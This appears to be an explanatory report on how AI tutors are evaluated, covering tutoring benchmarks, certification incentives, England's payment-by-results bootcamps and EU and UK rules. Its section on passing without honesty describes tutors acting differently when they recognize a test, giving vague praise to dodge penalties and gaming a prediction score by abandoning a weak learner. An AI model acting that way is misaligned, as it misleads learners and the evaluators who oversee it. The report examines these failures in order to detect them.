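AI developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring method. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on seven tasks, such as solving a problem, finding the first mistake in a student's solution and writing the tutor's next reply. A small model trained on teaching examples scores the replies against those of human teachers. This scoring model rated expert teachers' replies above novices' 84 percent of the time, so its scores are useful but far from perfect.

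GPT-4o solved 90 percent of the problems but was poor at finding students' mistakes. A model specialized in math solved 88 percent, but the scoring model rated its replies above a teacher's only 6 percent of the time. The benchmark covers only math, has no conversations longer than ten turns, and doesn't test for harmful replies. It also doesn't require the tutor to estimate how likely a student is to succeed later. Macina and colleagues warn that developers could train models to exploit the scoring model.

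*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition in which more than 50 teams built automatic graders to predict how people had rated tutors' replies to students' math mistakes. The ratings covered whether the reply recognized the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and made the next step clear. The winning scores ranged from 58 out of 100 for guidance to 72 for recognizing mistakes, on a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. Plain accuracy overstates how well the graders did. The best system matched the human rating on recognizing mistakes 88 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "yes" would have matched it 74 percent of the time.

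Every dialogue in the task contains a student error, so the task can't detect a grader that rewards tutors for finding fault with everything. The dialogues also stop at the tutor's reply, before the student has used it. In a side contest to identify which of nine tutors had written a reply, the best system scored 97 out of 100. Removing the tutor's name may therefore not stop an AI judge from favoring its own style.

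*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing honesty. It lists 48 risks in 11 categories, including the illusion of understanding and misrepresentation of what a student understands. Its 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations are designed to push tutors into behavior such as giving away answers. Three AI models vote on whether each response is harmful. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 900 replies and 300 conversations, with substantial agreement.

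In the paper's best-known result, the average rate of "pedagogical" harm rises from 17.7 percent with single questions to 77.8 percent in longer conversations. Pedagogical harm is only one of the 11 categories, and covers excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Across all the categories, harm rises by 6 to 11 percentage points depending on the subject, and harm from false or misleading information falls steeply. The longer conversations also use different questions, and the student gradually applies more pressure, so the results don't show what conversation length does by itself or how often tutors cause harm in ordinary use.

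SafeTutors' definition of harm is also debatable. If a student asks whether x = 2 solves 3x + 5 = 20, a reply that gives x = 5 and shows the working counts as unsafe. Giving answers did reduce learning in some trials, but people learned a lot from seeing finished cover letters. SafeTutors doesn't involve real learners, so it can't show which of the harms it lists reduce learning. It also covers only math, physics and chemistry, not work such as repairing a computer.

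Newer benchmarks improve on some of this. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which scores math tutors on six teaching principles and separately on basic tutoring skills. *SIT-Eval* (2026) uses 100 math problems to check tutors turn by turn against 12 rules written by experts. Its developers ran the two best models five times and had another AI judge re-mark the dialogues, which other benchmarks could easily do too. But both benchmarks score only the teaching and don't measure what a person can do afterwards.

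### OpenAI's measure of learning

OpenAI has announced a more ambitious system in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). AI classifiers pick out moments in ChatGPT conversations when someone is learning, and AI graders score how well those moments went. Others track changes in a learner's persistence and planning over months. The system also gives people standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can take in exam scores from schools.

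OpenAI began this work after a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. Students with access scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary online resources, but neuroscience scores showed no clear difference. The company concluded that one exam after a short session is not enough to judge lasting effects. It is now studying the new system with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia.

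The system had no published long-term results when OpenAI announced it in March 2026, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). OpenAI has since said that some of its questions may take years to answer, according to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. As announced, the system doesn't compare ChatGPT's predictions about learners with their later results, though exam scores from schools would make this possible. Without those scores, it relies heavily on OpenAI's models to judge conversations with OpenAI's own product.

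### Ways to pass without being honest

The scoring method can matter more than the choice of tutor. Lee and colleagues used different methods to score whether the simulated student in each of 2,250 tutoring dialogues solved a new problem afterwards. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1 percent as successes, while an AI judge that also accepted paraphrases and evidence of understanding counted 81.3 percent. Four AI judges broadly agreed with each other and with human annotators, so the gap wasn't due to one unusual judge. Their agreement shows that they applied a similar standard, but not that a real student would have learned anything, and simulated students are often too easy to teach. Evaluators should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

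A tutor that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real learners. Invented students with tidy mistakes are easy to recognize, so evaluators should use real work with the names removed. They could also show the tutor the same work in two separate conversations, only one of which includes a sentence saying it is an evaluation, and check whether the verdict changes. Comparing the tutor's predictions of who will pass with the actual results is harder to fake, since recognizing the test doesn't help it predict correctly. It might still predict more carefully than usual during a test, so it is best to score predictions it makes in everyday use.

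Tutors can also learn to be vague. If a developer penalizes false praise, training may favor remarks like "you're making real progress with networking", which are true of nearly everyone. In a planted-error test, an evaluator could mistake "check the order of your steps" for evidence that the tutor found the error. The evaluator should give credit only if the tutor says that wiping the disk would destroy the customer's files. A tutor can also be vague with numbers by giving 0.70 for everyone, which the measure of separation detects.

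It would be a mistake to train a tutor on the Brier score alone. A learner with a 50 percent chance of passing is as hard to predict as anyone can be, and contributes 0.25 to the expected score. If the tutor neglects her until her chance falls to 10 percent and then says 0.10, she contributes only

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

The tutor's score improves because it gave up on her. A developer who rewards accurate predictions must also reward learning.

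### Checks that can run after release

A company can keep comparing its tutor's predictions with exam results for as long as people use the tutor. Learners take the A+ exams unassisted, and someone outside the company marks them. Suppose that over three months the tutor gives 300 people a 0.9 chance each of passing, and 246 pass. If the predictions were accurate, about 270 should have passed, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 260, so the company should investigate.

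Exam results will miss most of the people whom the tutor rates as unready, because they won't book the exam. The company could offer a random sample of them a free, supervised practice exam. For a quicker check, it could pick one in 20 of the skills that the tutor marks as mastered and, a week later, give the learner a fresh task to do without help. Amanlou and colleagues similarly recommend keeping some quizzes or oral checks free of AI.

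The company can also run matched-pair and planted-error tests in the background. Each time the underlying model changes, the company can put the same stored work through the old and new versions before any learner uses the new one. This costs little, and no learner receives a false verdict.

Another useful measure is whether people act on what the tutor tells them. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) analyzed 10,235 student code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. An AI judge decided whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the student's next version, and whether the student had applied it correctly. The course used one tutor in fall 2024 and another in fall 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the later one first looked for likely misconceptions.

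The two tutors received similar ratings for teaching quality, between 88 and 100 percent on every dimension. Students' behavior differed more clearly. They used 64 to 74 percent of the earlier tutor's sentences, depending on the assignment, and 81 to 86 percent of the later one's. On the first assignment, they correctly applied an average of 26 percent of this advice from the earlier tutor and 56 percent from the later one. By the fourth, the share was slightly higher for the earlier tutor.

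The two groups of students took the course a year apart, so the tutor may not explain all of the difference. People had also checked the AI judge on only 20 interactions. A student who copies a correction exactly would score perfectly but could do so without learning anything. But if the clerk's tutor says it told her about a mistake and she repeats the mistake in her next attempt, someone should read the message to see whether it was clear.

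The company should also ask learners for their own estimates before each unassisted test. In Amanlou and colleagues' small statistics course, students with unrestricted AI tended to underrate themselves and students without AI tended to overrate themselves, while students trained to use AI well judged themselves most accurately. The researchers consider these results exploratory. A company with thousands of users could find out whether learners' estimates become more or less accurate the longer they use its tutor.

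## Who should certify the learner, and what the rules require

A company can run all of these tests on its own tutor and withhold bad results, so the payroll clerk and any employer who interviews her have good reason to want someone else to judge whether she has the skill. This is partly why driving instructors don't issue licenses. But universities have long examined their own students, so keeping a tutor out of certification needs some justification.

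### What a lenient certificate is worth

Suppose 100 people finish an A+ course, and 60 of them could do a technician's job. An independent exam passes 54 of the 60 and 8 of the other 40. The company that sells the tutor likes to advertise a high success rate, so it gives its own certificate to all 60 and to 28 of the others. An employer who hires someone who passed the exam gets a capable technician

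54 ÷ 62 = 87 percent

of the time. With the company's certificate, the figure is

60 ÷ 88 = 68 percent,

which is only slightly better than picking one of the 100 at random. These numbers are invented, but they show that leniency also hurts people who have the skill. If the clerk is one of the 60, the company's certificate doesn't distinguish her from the 28 who aren't ready. The exam unfairly fails six capable people, but they can take it again.

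The best argument for letting the tutor certify her is that it has recorded far more of her work. The two A+ exams last three hours in total, while the tutor may have recorded hundreds of hours of her practice. However, the tutor helped her with most of that practice, and the company gains if she passes. An exam body could reasonably use the tutor's records as extra evidence, but only after checking that such records predicted earlier learners' unassisted results.

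An independent exam also comes late. If the clerk misunderstands network addresses in week 3 of a 45-week evening course, she may not find out until the end. Short outside tests every couple of months would catch the mistake sooner, but someone has to pay for them.

Teachers already teach to the test, but AI tutors could do it on a larger scale. A tutor with 50,000 users could learn from their feedback which kinds of question come up. If the company trained it to raise pass rates, it would focus on those questions, and pass rates would rise faster than skill, even if the exam body were honest. The exam body's main defense is to keep writing new tasks, especially practical ones.

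CompTIA sells courses for its own exams, so it isn't completely independent of teaching either. But it has a reason to keep its standard up, because its certificate is worth little if employers stop trusting it.

### Testing people on the job's own tasks

An employer can instead test applicants with a work sample, such as repairing a faulty laptop. The employer will be paying whoever it hires, so it has the strongest reason to mark honestly. A work sample is also harder to cram for than a multiple-choice test.

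One task is not much evidence, though. Suppose a good applicant can fix 90 percent of common faults and a weak one 40 percent. With a single fault, the weak applicant has a 40 percent chance of passing. If the employer sets five faults and requires four correct repairs, the good applicant's chance is

5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.92,

and the weak applicant's is only 0.09. But five repairs take up much more of a technician's time, and the result is no use to the applicant when she applies elsewhere. For most employers, it probably makes sense to use the exam to narrow the field and then give a work sample to the few who remain. The tutor's own certificate could still help the clerk decide when to book the exam.

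### What the contract rewards

Even with an independent exam, the way a company gets paid affects how its tutor teaches.

| Payment for | Useful behavior it rewards | Harmful behavior it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Making it easy to sign up | Recruiting people whom the course doesn't suit |
| Use | Keeping people practicing | Dragging out lessons and repeating what they know |
| Completion | Helping people who are about to quit | Giving answers and declaring people ready early |
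| Certification | Covering everything in the exam | Cramming, and turning away weaker applicants |
| Later earnings | Teaching skills that employers want | Choosing people who would have earned well anyway |

Paying companies based on trainees' later earnings comes closest to what the clerk wants, but few companies could wait long enough for the money. Trainees at Project Quest took four years to show clearly higher earnings. Earnings also depend on the local job market, so a good tutor could look like a failure in a year when jobs are scarce.

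### Payment by results in England

The government paid providers of England's Skills Bootcamps partly by results. The bootcamps were courses for adults lasting up to 16 weeks, mostly in digital skills and truck driving in the early years. CFE Research's *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Education (DfE), covers courses in 2021–22. Providers received the first payment once a learner had started and completed five hours. They received the second when she finished and, in most cases, had the offer of a job interview. The third required a new job that used the skills, more responsibility in her current job or, for the self-employed, new work. Some later contracts split the fee 40/30/30 between these stages and others 45/35/20, according to the *DfE Skills Bootcamps technical funding guide from August 2025*.

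The targets were for 80 percent of learners to finish and 75 percent of finishers to have a good outcome, or 60 percent of all starters. In fact, 62 percent finished and 36 percent of starters had a good outcome. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much the courses helped.

FE Week's *Bootcamps*, a trade newspaper's account of the evaluation, reports that the targets also led some providers to favor "job-ready" applicants. CFE Research interviewed only 26 providers, so it is hard to tell how common this was. But people over 45 were less likely to finish and to have a good outcome, so providers with targets to meet had a reason to avoid people like the clerk.

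To see how strong that reason can be, suppose a £4,000 course with a 40/30/30 split costs the provider £2,800 per learner. A job-ready applicant has an 85 percent chance of finishing and a 60 percent chance of a good outcome. The provider can expect

£1,600 + 0.85 × £1,200 + 0.6 × £1,200 = £3,340

from her, a profit of £540. If the clerk's chances are 60 and 30 percent, it can expect £2,680 and will lose £120. The government would have to raise the outcome payment for people like her to £1,600 just for the provider to break even.

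If an AI tutor cut the cost of teaching to £200 per learner, the provider would make £1,400 from someone who quit after five hours, so it would no longer have a financial reason to turn the clerk away. It would still earn more if she finished, but signing up another learner might be easier than helping her through a difficult topic. A government that buys AI tutoring should therefore probably pay much less at the start than it would for a human-taught course.

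Payment by results also depends on who supplies the evidence. The Department counts completions and outcomes from the dates it paid providers, according to its *Skills bootcamps outcomes*, so the official figures are partly a record of successful claims. Completion usually required an interview offer, and 65 percent of starters in 2022–23 counted as completing. Yet only about 24 percent of learners in a survey said they had been offered the interview or had one lined up, according to FE Week's *Bootcamp job interviews treated as tick box exercise third year participants say*. The gap is large, although the survey was small, and self-employed people and those sent by their employers didn't need an interview.

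*Fake employer used for 'fraudulent' skills bootcamp cash claims* (Camden, 2026) reports that the Department has accused one provider, CoGrammar, of submitting 155 false claims for interview offers from a made-up employer. CoGrammar denies defrauding the Department and is suing it for unpaid fees. It also disputes the Department's audit, which rejected 4,231 of the company's 11,663 claims. The Department had already changed its position from being owed about £45,000 to paying £1.5 million after the company pointed out errors. Whoever is right, checking thousands of emails about interviews is a poor way to measure results. Exam results sent directly by the exam body would be much harder to fake.

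### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, keep technical records and state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including evaluating learning outcomes in education and vocational training.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the language model underneath a tutor, so the tutor's exemption may depend on whether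 regulators count the replacement as a significant change.

Most tutors may fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) cover adult education, both formal and non-formal (planned courses outside the formal curriculum), but limit the category to assessments that count toward a final grade, a qualification or a similar decision. They exclude ordinary feedback during a course and give intelligent tutoring systems as an example of an excluded use.

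That is a narrow reading of the Act. Its wording, reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), covers evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe a tutor that chooses the next exercise from a mastery estimate. A court could disagree with the Commission. The guidelines are also still a draft, with the final version planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high risk guidelines*, 2026).

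Under the draft, an AI tutor that a payroll clerk in Lyon chose to use for study at home would not be high-risk. It would normally be high-risk if it led to a certificate that public authorities recognized, but apparently not if it led to a badge that employers trusted but no authority recognized. If she studied at a college and her teacher used the tutor's end-of-unit reports to help decide her grade, the tutor would be high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. So would an AI system that a training institution used to watch for cheating in a certification exam.

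Drawing the line here is defensible. A wrong hint or an optimistic progress bar does limited damage if an independent exam follows, and heavy paperwork for every practice exercise could keep small companies out of the market. But even with an exam, the clerk has still lost the months she spent on a course with misleadingly good progress reports.

### England's standards and US guidance

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, covers a tutor's behaviour more directly. Under these standards, products should not flatter users, mislead them or show unjustified confidence. A tutor that told the clerk she was certain to pass would probably break this rule. Products should also not prolong conversations to increase engagement or revenue, which is the main danger when payment depends on use.

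The section on cognitive development says tutors should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. They should also track how often learners ask the system to do their thinking for them, and report it to teachers. These measures would help prevent the copying that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. But the standards also say that products should not give complete worked examples by default, with narrow exceptions. This rule may be too strict for a beginner like the clerk, who may learn faster from a worked diagnosis than from a failed attempt.

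It is unclear how far the standards cover adults. They are guidance rather than law, apply to England, and are aimed mainly at companies that supply schools and colleges. English colleges teach many adults, and the text doesn't exclude them, although it repeatedly refers to child development and child safety. Someone who buys a tutor to use at home gets little protection from the standards and has no teacher to read the reports.

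In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued an AI Literacy Framework for the public workforce and education systems. The framework concerns teaching people to use AI rather than AI tutoring. Its five content areas include directing AI effectively and evaluating its outputs (Girdley, 2026, *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy*). It creates no new legal requirements, according to *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

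### The figure nobody has to publish

None of these rules requires a company to publish how often learners fail after its tutor rates them as ready. They also don't require a delayed, unassisted test, or stop a company from certifying the people it teaches. The EU's accuracy statement applies only to high-risk systems, and a company could use it to report a different measure, such as how often its marks agree with a teacher's.

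England's standards come closest to requiring evidence that an AI tutor can judge when a learner is ready for an exam, because they expect suppliers to back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". A company that advertises this ability should therefore have evidence for it. But if the company doesn't advertise it, the tutor can still tell learners privately that they are ready, without that evidence.

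A government that pays for tutoring could, without a new law, make part of the fee depend on the company recording the date the tutor declared each learner ready. It could also have the exam body send the results directly, with the learner's consent. It would need to know how many people the tutor never declared ready and how much learners knew at the start, since a company could otherwise improve its results by accepting only strong applicants. For a course like the A+, the exam results already exist, so this should be cheaper than checking whether thousands of interview offers were real.
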